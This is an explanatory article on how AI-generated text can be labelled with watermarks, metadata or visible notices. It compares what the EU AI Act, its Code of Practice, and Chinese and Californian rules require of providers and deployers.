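# Labelling AI-generated text: whether metadata or visible notices can satisfy the rules

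## What it means to label AI-generated text

Labelling AI-generated text means adding some sign that an AI system produced or altered it. The system is usually a large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the text can be anything from a product description to a storm warning. People find it increasingly hard to tell such text from human writing, and some governments now require labels on some of it. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the EU's requirement and has applied since 2 August 2026.

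AI-generated text can be labelled with metadata, which is information about the text stored alongside it in a file, or with a visible notice such as "AI-generated". Both look easy to add, but it is harder to say whether either satisfies the rules, because plain text has no obvious place to store a label and the rules call for labels that serve two quite different audiences.

The EU rules are meant to reduce the risk of deception, impersonation, misinformation and fraud, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A label does this only indirectly, since text can be accurate or false with or without one. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary rulebook on the subject, points out that a label shows where a text came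 from but doesn't indicate whether to trust it.

### Marks for software, notices for people

A label on AI-generated text can be a machine-readable mark or a visible notice. A machine-readable mark is a signal in the content, or attached to it, that software can detect. Search engines and social networks need such marks because they handle far more text than their staff could read, but readers may never notice them. A visible notice uses words or an icon to tell readers that an AI system generated or altered the text. The EU offers free icons for this, which combine the capital letters "AI" with the word "generated" or "modified". EU documents tend to use "marking" for signals meant for software and "labelling" for notices meant for people, while in ordinary speech "label" covers both.

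A mark that only software can read does little to tell readers that a text is AI-generated. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has begun to mark its models' text in a way that people cannot see. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, says the detection tool is open to organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to selected business customers. A resident who wonders whether AI wrote a paragraph on a town website cannot check for the mark. The European Commission says that anyone who publishes a deep fake, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video, cannot rely on the invisible mark inside it to meet the labelling rules, because people can't perceive that mark directly. The Commission does not say the same about text, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, a law firm's note, argues that the principle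 should extend to it. That is probably right, since the Commission also expects notices on text to be perceptible without any technical tool.

A visible notice cannot replace a machine-readable mark either. A program can search a page for the words "AI-generated", but it will also find them in a human-written newspaper column about AI-generated articles. Nothing ties the phrase to the text it describes, and anyone can type it or delete it. The Commission accepts visible labels as a complement to a machine-readable mark but still expects the mark.

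### Characters, tokens and files

Text is difficult to label mainly because it contains so little. Each letter, digit, punctuation mark or space is a character, and Unicode, the worldwide standard for representing text, assigns every character a number. MDN's *Code point*, a reference page for web developers, gives the example of the capital "A", whose number is U+0041. Plain text is only a sequence of such characters. The sentence "The wall is 2 m high." has 21 characters, so a program needs only 21 numbers to reproduce it, and those numbers include no font, author's name or date.

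Bontcheva and colleagues call this free-form text, such as the text in a chat or on a website. They contrast it with containerised text, which sits inside a structured file such as a PDF, a Word document or an HTML file (the format of web pages). The same paragraph can count as either. A web page reaches the browser as an HTML file, which has room for plenty of extra information, but the words a visitor sees and selects with a mouse are free-form text.

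Metadata is extra information stored in a file, such as the author's name and the date of the last change in a Word document, which someone reading a printout never sees. An AI company can use metadata to include a digitally signed statement that its system produced the file. Plain text has no space for this information, and Bontcheva and colleagues write that it "cannot transport metadata".

Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. "Floodgate", for example, might come out as "flood" followed by "gate". The drafters of the Code consider a text below 200 tokens too short to mark reliably through its wording. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, relays an estimate that 200 tokens are roughly 150 words.

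A statistical watermark marks a text through a pattern in the model's word choices, which a detector with a secret key can test for. When two words fit about equally well, such as "risen" and "climbed" for a river, the model sometimes chooses between them according to the key. One such choice proves nothing, but a few hundred can add up to decent evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the technique as a way to determine how likely it is that Claude had a part in writing a text. The technology news site IT-Online reports that Anthropic adapted its version from SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's watermark adds nothing to the text, not even hidden characters.

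Anthropic also attaches metadata to some generated files. The United Nations University lists image formats such as .png and .jpg among the files that get a signed record of origin, while the text that Claude writes gets the watermark. Anthropic therefore already needs two techniques to comply with the same law, and the format of the output determines which one applies.

### Who has to add the label

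The AI Act divides the work of labelling between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name; Anthropic is the provider of Claude. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes, as a newspaper does when its editors draft articles with a chatbot.

EU law requires providers to put detectable, machine-readable marks in their systems' output. It also requires deployers to tell readers when text they publish on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

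The deployer is normally the organisation. In the European Commission's reading, an employee who types the prompt on the employer's instructions is not a separate deployer. A platform that only passes on what others have made is neither a provider nor a deployer, while an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use can be both. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, remarks that labelling "is not self-executing": somebody has to decide what counts as AI-generated, who labels it, what the label should say and where it goes. With text, different people can make these decisions without knowing what the others did.

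### One text in four places

Suppose an official asks a commercial chatbot for 300 words on the town's flood defences. The official copies the answer from the chat window into an email to a colleague, pastes it into a Word file as a draft notice a week later, and finally pastes it into a page on the town's website. The company behind the chatbot is the provider. The town is the deployer, even though the official typed the request.

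The wording can stay the same as the text moves from the chat window to a Word file to a website, but its format and readership change. In the chat window it is free-form text. The Word file has metadata, but the word processor creates it, and it will probably name the official as the author. The web page's format also has room for metadata. The readership grows from one person to a colleague or two, and then to anyone with an internet connection. The change in readership matters legally because the deployer's duty covers only text that it publishes.

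The company, the official and the town's web editor could each have labelled the text. The company could have watermarked the wording, printed "AI-generated" above the answer, or offered a button that adds such a notice, which Bontcheva and colleagues encourage but don't require. The official could have typed a notice into the email or the draft, and the web editor could have put the EU icon next to the headline. Any of them could also have removed a label that somebody else had added, perhaps without noticing. Which of the four places would still have a label, and who would have had to add it?

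The case is more awkward if the official wrote the 300 words and asked the chatbot only to correct the grammar. The European Commission exempts this kind of standard editing from the marking duty. Yet Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices that use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI mark on them. Barnes & Thornburg point out that a detected watermark does not show that Claude wrote a text from scratch, or that no human contributed much to it. If a detector reported a mark on the town's web page, a resident might well conclude, wrongly, that a machine had written the flood advice.

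### Whether a label is possible and whether it is enough

Whether a text can carry a label depends on characters, files and software, and the answer is the same in every country. The law determines whether that label is sufficient, and the answer varies with the country, who is asking and what the text is for. People often confuse these two questions, but a yes to either one does not imply a yes to the other.

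A text can carry a label and still not satisfy the rules. In the European Commission's view, a provider that marks its output but gives nobody the means to detect the mark has not complied. The Commission also would not consider a notice clear if it appeared only in terms of use that few people read. In the running case, a watermark that remained intact on the website would not settle whether the town owed its residents a notice.

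A text can also satisfy the law with no label, or with fewer than usual. Article 50 requires technical solutions to be robust and reliable only as far as this is technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore ask for two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, on most content that can spread online, but accept the watermark alone on free-form text because they concluded that plain text can't carry metadata. They also exempt text under 200 tokens from the watermark. The town need not print a notice on the flood text if a competent person at the town hall checks its substance and the town takes editorial responsibility for it.

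Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a definitive interpretation of the AI Act, and it has not yet done so. For now, complying with the Act mostly means satisfying the European Commission's interpretation, although the Commission's Guidelines are not binding. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. A company may use its own method instead, but must convince the authorities that it works.

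### What each kind of evidence can settle

Legal texts and official guidance can establish who must provide which label to whom, though a court may later decide otherwise. They are poor evidence that a label works. Finding that out requires examining the text itself, and the easiest place to start is the specification of a format. If the format has no field for metadata, no experiment is needed to show that metadata won't fit. If it has one, the specification is less help, because the programs people use may still ignore or erase the field.

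Researchers test a watermark by running marked and unmarked texts through a detector and measuring its error rates. These include the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly reports as marked. The results apply to the models, text lengths and edits tested, and may not carry over to a 300-word notice that an official has half rewritten.

Only experiments on readers can show whether people see a visible notice, understand it, or believe the text less because of it. The EU tested its icons on people in several member states before releasing them, and Bontcheva and colleagues report that versions with a plain word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than versions without one. That is a good reason to put a word on the icon, but it is weaker evidence about a resident skimming a council page on a phone, because survey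 participants are asked to pay attention.

Studies of labels in use fill some of that gap, though the available records are often unusual. Sekwenz examined an EU database in which online platforms report their moderation decisions. Of about 153 million statements about synthetic media, about 130 million concerned removing content and only 1.4 million concerned labelling. Sekwenz warns against concluding that platforms rarely label, because the platforms file the statements themselves, the figures count statements rather than distinct items, and the database can't show how often platforms label content without reporting it there.

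## What the EU rules require for text

The AI Act is a regulation, so it directly binds companies and public bodies in every EU country. Its articles contain the duties. The recitals that precede them explain the legislators' intent, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty on its own. The Guidelines and the Code rank lower still, since neither binds a court, but they contain most of the detail because Article 50 covers text in only a few sentences.

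This ranking matters in deciding whether metadata or a notice is enough. For instance, the idea that AI output needs two layers of marking comes from the voluntary Code. The AI Act itself requires a mark that works but doesn't specify the technique.

### What a provider's mark has to do

Article 50(2) covers providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text. These providers must ensure that the output is marked in a machine-readable format and that people can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission's Guidelines explain these terms one by one.

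A mark is machine-readable if software can easily find, recognise and extract it without human help. For the mark to be "detectable" as well, the provider must give people who may come across the content a way to check it, with a result that a person can read. Under Article 50(5), people must get this information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For marks, the Commission takes first exposure to be the moment when somebody decides to check a text and opens the detector. This reading is generous to providers who use invisible marks, because they can comply even though most readers never think of checking.

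An effective solution detects the provider's own marks and lets people tell that provider's output from other content. A reliable solution does this accurately under normal conditions, across the full range of content the system produces. A robust solution stays accurate after common alterations or deliberate attacks have changed the content. Solutions are interoperable if different companies' marks and detectors work together, so that people can check a text whichever technique its provider used.

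Robustness looks like the hardest of these requirements to meet for text. In ordinary use, people usually paste a chatbot's answer somewhere else, cut a paragraph and change a few words.

The duty applies only as far as marking is "technically feasible". The European Commission judges feasibility objectively. A technique is feasible if a provider could implement it for that type of content with technology available today. A start-up is not exempt because it lacks engineers, but no company has to invent a new method. Cost also matters, particularly where an expensive technique would do little to help people recognise AI content. Providers also have to keep up with the state of the art, by which the Commission means accepted good practice, not the latest experimental research. A marking method that satisfies Article 50(2) in 2026 could therefore fall short a few years later, even if the law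 does not change.

### Where metadata alone is enough

Recital 133 lists techniques that providers might use, including metadata, watermarks, cryptographic methods of proving where content came from, logging and fingerprints. With logging, the provider keeps a record of what its system produced and checks suspect texts against it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the content, which the provider can store instead of the content itself.

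The European Commission lets providers use one or more of the techniques on this list, but the overall solution must meet the four requirements. It accepts "less robust metadata markings" on their own only in narrowly defined cases. Its example is a generative AI system built into a car's navigation, where the output is mainly instructions and technical barriers stop anyone from exporting it. A chatbot is close to the opposite case, since much of its purpose is to produce text that users can copy elsewhere.

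Some output needs no mark because few people will see it. The Commission allows this for industrial and business applications if the output is strictly technical, only a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the organisations concerned will use it, and safeguards keep it inside the company. Repair instructions that a factory's AI system writes for its own engineers could qualify. The town's flood text would meet none of these conditions.

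### Which text counts

For the purposes of Article 50(2), text is a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and understand. A document that mixes human and AI writing also counts. The article makes exceptions for standard editing, for changes that do not substantially alter the user's input, and for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The first two exceptions depend on whether the AI system has materially changed the meaning, style or intent of the text.

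The European Commission also treats some output as outside the article altogether. Its examples give a fairly clear picture of where the line runs:

| What the AI system produces | Must the provider mark it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of a report | Yes | The system changes the content, not just its presentation |
| A rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes | This goes beyond standard editing |
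| Corrected grammar and light polishing | No | Standard editing |
| A translation | No | A minor alteration, on the Commission's list |
| A single word, image caption or button label | No | Too short a string of characters |
| Source code | No | A computer is meant to run it |
| Messages between AI agents that no person sees | No | They have no human reader |
| A model's intermediate reasoning | No | A processing step, not content in the article's sense |

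One chatbot can produce everything in this table, and whether the marking duty applies depends on the output. A provider must therefore either determine for each request whether its system is writing or only editing, or mark everything, including some exempt text.

When Bontcheva and colleagues published the first draft of the Code in December 2025, they listed the marking of software code and very short texts as open questions. The final Guidelines exclude source code from Article 50(2), even though it consists of text characters. The European Commission reasons that the article exists to help people recognise AI content, while code is meant for a computer to execute. The exclusion also covers database queries, configuration files and comments that form an integral part of the code. The explanation that a chatbot prints above a block of code is presumably ordinary text, since people are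 meant to read it.

A provider may still choose to mark code. According to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, Anthropic leaves its watermark out of code "where an exact output is required" but can use it in comments within the code. Many of those comments are probably excluded too, so marking them goes beyond what Article 50(2) requires.

### When a publisher owes readers a notice

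The deployer's duty to disclose AI-generated or manipulated text comes from the second subparagraph of Article 50(4). The European Commission splits this duty into three conditions.

First, the deployer has to publish the text, which means making it accessible to a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people. This includes a newspaper behind a paywall, but not professional correspondence or posts on an organisation's internal network, so the official in the running case does not need to put a notice on the email to a colleague or on the Word draft.

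The text must also be meant to inform, by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Finally, it must concern a matter of public interest, which the Commission interprets broadly. Politics, public services, health, security, consumer safety and the environment all count, as does any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. Local matters count too. The Commission's examples include a weather institute's storm warning on social media, a listed company's report to investors and a lifestyle article comparing diets for a particular disease. Fantasy novels are not covered, nor are a consultant's advice to a client or advertisements that make no claims about things like health or safety. Advice on a town's flood defences is almost certainly covered.

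Some of the boundaries produce odd results. In the Commission's view, a news summary that a chatbot gives to the person who asked for it does not count as published, and this seems to hold even if many people ask for much the same summary. A resident who posts an AI-written complaint about the flood wall in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer and does not have to disclose the use of AI, but the company behind the chatbot must still mark the text. A town that posts an AI-written reply must disclose that AI wrote it, unless the human-review exemption applies.

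Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable, and readers must receive it no later than when they first encounter the text. The European Commission explains "clear" as noticeable, accessible and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" as easy to tell apart from its surroundings. For text about a matter of public interest, it expects the notice at the start. First exposure is counted separately for each reader, so someone who opens the town's page a year after publication must also see the notice. An announcement in the previous year's newsletter is not enough.

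Metadata cannot meet this requirement. Readers must be able to perceive the notice without technical tools or special steps, and finding an entry in a file's properties requires opening a menu. Existing accessibility law also applies, including the EU directive on public bodies' websites. If the town uses an icon, a blind resident's screen reader should be able to announce it.

### The exemption for human review

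To leave the notice off, a deployer needs both human review (or editorial control) and editorial responsibility.

The European Commission says the review must be done by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor or similar body can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and actually does so. Spelling checks, quick approvals by someone who has not engaged with the content, and reviews by another AI system don't count, and neither does merely having an editorial policy. For example, the Commission says AI-generated articles need a notice if a second AI system edits them and a human then only glances over the grammar.

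The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the review. Suppose a flood engineer at the town hall checks and approves all 300 words, and the web editor then asks a chatbot to cut them to 150. The town now has to add a notice or have somebody check the shorter version.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The responsible person can be an individual, an editorial board or a company, and the Commission expects their identity and contact details to be public and easy to find. It allows a website to put those details in its terms and conditions, but not the notice itself.

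Signatories of the Code need to name the responsible person and document how their organisation ensures adequate review, but they don't have to record each review, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). This saves newsrooms a lot of paperwork, but an authority investigating a particular article may find a good review policy without any evidence of whether someone read that article properly.

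The duties of providers and deployers can differ widely for translations. The European Commission includes AI translations among the minor alterations that need no machine-readable mark. But it also gives an AI-supported translation, checked by a person, as an example of text that needs no notice because of human review. This implies that some translations do need a notice. A town that uses a chatbot to translate its flood advice for foreign residents, and publishes the result unread, probably has to include one.

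Human review removes the deployer's duty to print a notice, but not the provider's duty to mark the text. A carefully edited newspaper article can therefore have an AI watermark in its wording and no notice above it, and both the newspaper and the AI company will have complied.

### How the Code changed between drafts

The Code turns the general terms of Article 50 into specific measures. Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office, the European Commission's AI department, led the drafting. More than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part in the process, which the Commission says began in September 2025.

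The first draft, of December 2025, already called for several layers of marking. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, quotes the draft's headings, which covered metadata, watermarks "interwoven within the content" and fingerprinting or logging "where necessary". Bontcheva and colleagues allowed logging or fingerprinting where metadata and watermarks were unreliable, and gave text as their example. At that stage, an AI company might have met its duty for text by keeping a searchable record of its chatbot's answers. WITNESS thought the layered approach feasible and supported it, but wanted marks to leave out personal information by default.

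A second draft followed on 5 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. It was more definite about the layers, which HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes as digitally signed metadata combined with an imperceptible watermark, where technically feasible, with logging or fingerprinting as an optional fallback. The drafters also wanted signatories to build a shared detection interface that would run on an ordinary computer and work with every provider's marks. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this cooperation would have been mandatory.

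The final version of 10 June 2026 is based on the premise that no single technique can currently meet all four legal requirements, so two layers are the norm. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, in *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), every format that supports metadata needs both a watermark and metadata with a digital signature and a timestamp. The two exceptions, for which one layer is enough, are free-form text and AI systems sealed inside physical products, such as a vending machine that displays recommendations.

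The same answer can thus need different marks depending on its form. If the official asks the chatbot for a finished Word file, the company has to supply signed metadata as well as a watermark. The Code requires only the watermark if the official copies the same words from the chat window.

If no single technique can meet the four requirements, then a watermark alone presumably doesn't meet them on free-form text either. The exception for such text makes sense only because Article 50(2) requires no more than is technically feasible, and the drafters concluded that a second layer was not feasible.

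Logging lost its special role. A provider may still keep records or fingerprints as a supplement, but Gleiss Lutz says it cannot rely on them as its only means of compliance. This may be the most important change between the drafts for text, because a signatory that finds watermarking difficult can no longer use a database of past answers instead and has to find a way to mark the words themselves.

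### Texts under 200 tokens

The final version also added the length threshold, and lawyers disagree about what it does. Freshfields reads it as an exemption, so that providers must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Gleiss Lutz reads it as still requiring a watermark on all content, with looser reliability requirements for very short texts.

The difference affects many texts, because a storm alert, a social media post or a short chatbot answer can easily be under 200 tokens. On Freshfields' reading, such a text may have no machine-readable mark at all, because the Code exempts it from the watermark and its format cannot carry metadata. Gleiss Lutz's reading is that it has a watermark, though one that may not be detectable with much confidence. Freshfields' reading fits better with how most commentators describe the threshold, but a cautious provider could watermark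 short texts anyway.

The Code's 200-token threshold also differs from the European Commission's exclusion for short strings, which covers single words, captions and labels, all far shorter than 200 tokens. A 100-word notice therefore seems to fall under Article 50(2) even if it needs no watermark under the Code. A signatory can cite the Code, but a provider that has not signed would have to argue that reliable marking at that length is not technically feasible, which may well be true.

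The deployer's duty has no 200-token threshold. An unreviewed 40-word storm warning that informs the public needs a visible notice, even if it is hard to watermark.

### Who can use the detectors

Under the Code, a provider must offer a detector, normally for free. It can be a program, an online service or a public specification that others can build on. Gleiss Lutz adds that a provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee when a user sends too many requests and the detector is expensive to run. Authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations always get free and unrestricted access. The provider must delete the submitted data immediately after the check.

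Gleiss Lutz reports that providers may reserve less reliable detection results, such as those for very short texts, for verified experts, who are better placed to interpret them. The law firm PLMJ describes a wider restriction, in which watermark detection in free-form text as a whole counts as less reliable and only specialists have access. Anthropic's detector, which is closed to the general public, looks closer to what PLMJ describes.

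There is a decent case for restricting access to detection. A false alarm about a student's essay or an official's report can do damage, and a layperson may not know how much weight to give a borderline score. But the European Commission says in the Guidelines that the means of detection must be available to people who may be exposed to the content, and it counts all such people among the beneficiaries of Article 50(2). That plainly includes a resident reading the town's website. It isn't obvious how the Guidelines and the Code fit together. Since the Commission has accepted the Code as adequate, a signatory that limits access in line with it is probably safe for now.

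Detectors also have to work with one another. At present, someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a text may have to try each company's detector in turn, and a negative result from one reveals nothing about the others. Freshfields sets out four ways for signatories to fix this:

- a standard online interface that passes each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
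- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
- any other solution that works comparably well

The March draft would have made the shared detector compulsory, but the detector is now only one of the choices. The signpost seems least promising for free-form text because it would need a place in the wording that any program could read.

### Where the visible notice goes

For deployers, the Code mostly covers the design and placement of notices. According to Gleiss Lutz, a notice on text belongs above it or at the top, near the headline or in the introductory lines. Readers must be able to recognise it immediately, without clicking. An "AI-generated" line in the footer of the town's page would not meet this standard, even if it were correctly worded.

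Deployers don't have to use the EU icons and may choose an equivalent icon or label. The first draft proposed that every notice follow a common classification separating "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. Freshfields reports that the drafters dropped this. The separate icons for generated and modified content still reflect it slightly. Most deployers will probably welcome the change, since it is often hard to say which category applies to a text that both an official and a chatbot have repeatedly rewritten.

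### Deadlines

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act shortly before then, gave some providers more time. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) stress that the extension covers only the marking duty in Article 50(2), and only for systems that were on the market before 2 August. Providers of those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers of newer systems had to comply immediately, and deployers got no extension. For four months, a town could therefore be required to put a notice on text from a chatbot whose provider did not yet have to mark its output.

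The Code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. The AI Act does not set this deadline, so it applies only to signatories. Everyone else must already meet the Act's general requirement of interoperability, as far as that is technically feasible.

The European Commission does not expect anyone to mark or label text that a deployer published before 2 August 2026. The notice requirement depends on the date of publication, so if the official generated the flood text in July and the town published it in September, the town needed a notice or a proper human review.

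### Fines and the effect of signing

A provider or deployer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, while the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Anyone can file a complaint.

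Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it has complied. The European Commission and national authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may treat doing so as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. In practice, regulators are likely to judge them against the Code too.

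However, Gleiss Lutz points out that signing the Code creates no legal presumption of compliance, and that authorities can find a violation even if a company has followed it. The firm also thinks that some organisations, such as media companies with sound editorial procedures, may gain little from signing.

Companies can sign the section for providers, the section for deployers or both, but they cannot pick individual commitments within a section, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). They can withdraw later, but they then lose the benefits. The Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026. The provider section had 103 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.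 The deployer section had 219, including several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, Barcelona's provincial council and Harghita County Council in Romania.

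## What other countries' rules accept for text

China and South Korea require labels for AI-generated text, while California and India limit their labelling duties to images, audio and video. China and South Korea also rely more on visible notices than the EU does, and a chatbot's provider can often put the notice in the interface without changing the text.

### The visible label in China

China has the most detailed rules for text. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually called the Measures, sets out the main duties. The mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, 国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), gives the technical detail. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

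Both documents distinguish explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, from implicit labels, which are in a file's data and hard to notice. The EU makes a similar distinction, but it makes the deployer responsible for the notice on a published text, while China makes the company that runs the AI service responsible for both kinds of label.

A service has to add the visible label if its output could confuse or mislead the public. The standard lists chat and writing services that imitate a person as a typical case, so an ordinary chatbot is almost certainly covered. Neither document exempts short texts or limits the duty to matters of public interest.

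The label on a text can be a phrase or a small badge. A phrase must include "AI" or the Chinese term for it, 人工智能, together with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both. The standard's example, "AI生成", is four characters long. A badge needs only the letters "AI". The label can go at the start of the text, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, and its font and colour must be legible. There is no minimum size for a label on text, although the lettering on an AI-generated image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. The European Commission is stricter about position and expects the notice on a public-interest text to appear at the start.

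A provider can also label the interface instead of the text. The standard accepts a notice that stays visible near the text, at the top or bottom of the screen, or in the background. One line at the bottom of the chat window could therefore cover every answer the official in the running case receives.

That line is not included when the official copies an answer. The Measures partly address this by requiring a visible label in files produced by any download, copy or export function the provider offers. If there is a "copy" button below an answer, it would be sensible for the provider to add "AI生成" to the copied text. But the clause mentions only files, and a few sentences on a clipboard may not count as a file. Selecting the words with a mouse also probably does not count as a function the provider offers.

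### Metadata for text that is never in a file

Files need metadata as well as a visible label. The metadata must identify the content as AI-generated, name the provider (or give its code) and include a unique number for the content. The standard prescribes a metadata field with "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name. One entry is "1" if the content is AI-generated, "2" if it may be and "3" if it is suspected to be. Other entries identify the provider and the platform that distributed the file.

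The field also has room for a digital signature, but the signature is optional. Somebody with basic software could therefore write a false entry into a file, and readers would have no technical way to detect it. The EU's Code requires a signature.

The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, and the standard expressly sets no requirement for them. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires only a watermark for free-form text.

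The standard gives examples of metadata for image, audio and video files, but none for text. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted a separate guide to metadata in text files on 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content* (2025). MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports that it was one of six guides the committee issued to support the Measures.

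The Measures define file metadata as descriptive information embedded in a file's header, the part that precedes the content. An answer in a chat window has no header of its own. On the most natural reading, the metadata duty begins only when the provider's system produces a file, for example because the official asks for a Word document, and until then the provider owes only the visible label. A strict regulator could argue that the answer reaches the browser as data of some kind, but the official never sees that data and loses it when copying the words.

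The duty seems to apply to .txt files because they are files, but they contain only characters and have no header for the AIGC field.

### What Chinese platforms and users must do

A Chinese platform, unlike one in the EU, has to check the metadata of the files it distributes and add a prominent notice of its own, whose wording depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the notice must say that it is.
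- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content as AI-generated, the notice must say that it may be.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice must say that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

In all of these cases, the platform must also record its findings and its own name or code in the file's metadata.

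This system works much better for files than for pasted text. If the official uploads the flood advice as a labelled Word file, the platform can read the metadata and add a definite notice. If the official pastes the same 300 words into a post, the platform finds no metadata, even if the chatbot's provider did everything correctly. If the official then declares that the text is AI-generated, the platform adds only a "may be" notice. Without a declaration, the platform has to spot a leftover "AI生成" label or guess from the style.

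Users who publish AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the EU's rules, the Measures make no exception for private individuals or for text that an editor has checked, so a resident who posted an AI-written complaint about the flood wall would have to declare it.

The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. An official who loses a label by copying a paragraph has probably not acted maliciously, but whoever publishes the text must still declare it as AI-generated.

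Up to three parties can thus be responsible for labelling one post. The law article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* (roughly, "Review and Positioning of AIGC Labelling Obligations") criticises the Measures for overlapping duties, inconsistent standards of performance and a lack of rules on remedies. For text, the overlap has some value because a later party can replace a label that an earlier one lost. But it also makes fault harder to assign when a post has no label.

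### Unlabelled output on request

A Chinese provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. The user agreement must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how it is used. The provider must then keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months.

This exception removes only the visible label, so an AI-generated Word file still needs its metadata. But for an answer in a chat window, the visible label was probably the only one required. The official could therefore lawfully receive 300 words with no label, and the only record that a machine wrote them would be the provider's log, which the provider could delete after six months.

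Under this exception, the Measures let a provider rely on a log alone, which the EU's Code does not allow. The provider also doesn't have to let the public check a text against its records. Still, the exception suits legitimate users, such as a company that wants AI-written drafts without "AI生成" in every paragraph, and it makes the person who decides whether to publish responsible for labelling.

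### Why California left text out

The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, began to apply in August 2026. Its most recent amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. According to the bill text published by CalMatters (2026), AI companies must put hidden information about origin into images, video and audio, or any combination of them, as far as technically feasible, but the requirement does not cover text. The information includes the company's name, the AI system's name and version, and the date and time.

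The Act still defines generative AI to include systems that produce text, so the company behind a chatbot is subject to it. However, the Act places no duties on the company for the chatbot's text. If the official asks for a flood-safety poster as an image, the company must mark the image, but it does not have to mark the same sentences in a chat window.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) analyses an earlier version of the bill, from March 2024, which required a visible notice on AI-generated text and a statement in the output's metadata. The notice had to be permanent or difficult to remove where technically feasible. Even this version did not require an imperceptible mark on text.

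In TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker) Oppose as Amended* (2024), a coalition of trade associations objected that "there isn't a program that can watermark text" and argued that the bill should stop referring to it. The objection was slightly odd, because the bill asked for a visible notice on text and a hidden mark on other media. But the coalition had a point about permanence, because anyone can quickly delete a visible notice from text.

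By June 2024, the bill's supporters in the legislature had accepted much of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) explains that the bill excluded text because embedding disclosures in it was "not yet feasible at scale". The committee also noticed that the draft covered "other digital content", which a court might take to include text, and suggested clarifying this. The summary of the duties in the enacted version, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, no longer includes that phrase.

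That reason is less convincing now that AI companies watermark text to comply with EU law. Yet the same committee repeated its earlier remark almost word for word in its June 2026 analysis of SB 1000, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), saying it was "far less clear" how to watermark text than images and video.

Article 50 requires EU providers to do more as text watermarks improve, but better watermarks won't change California's requirements for text unless the legislature amends the Act again.

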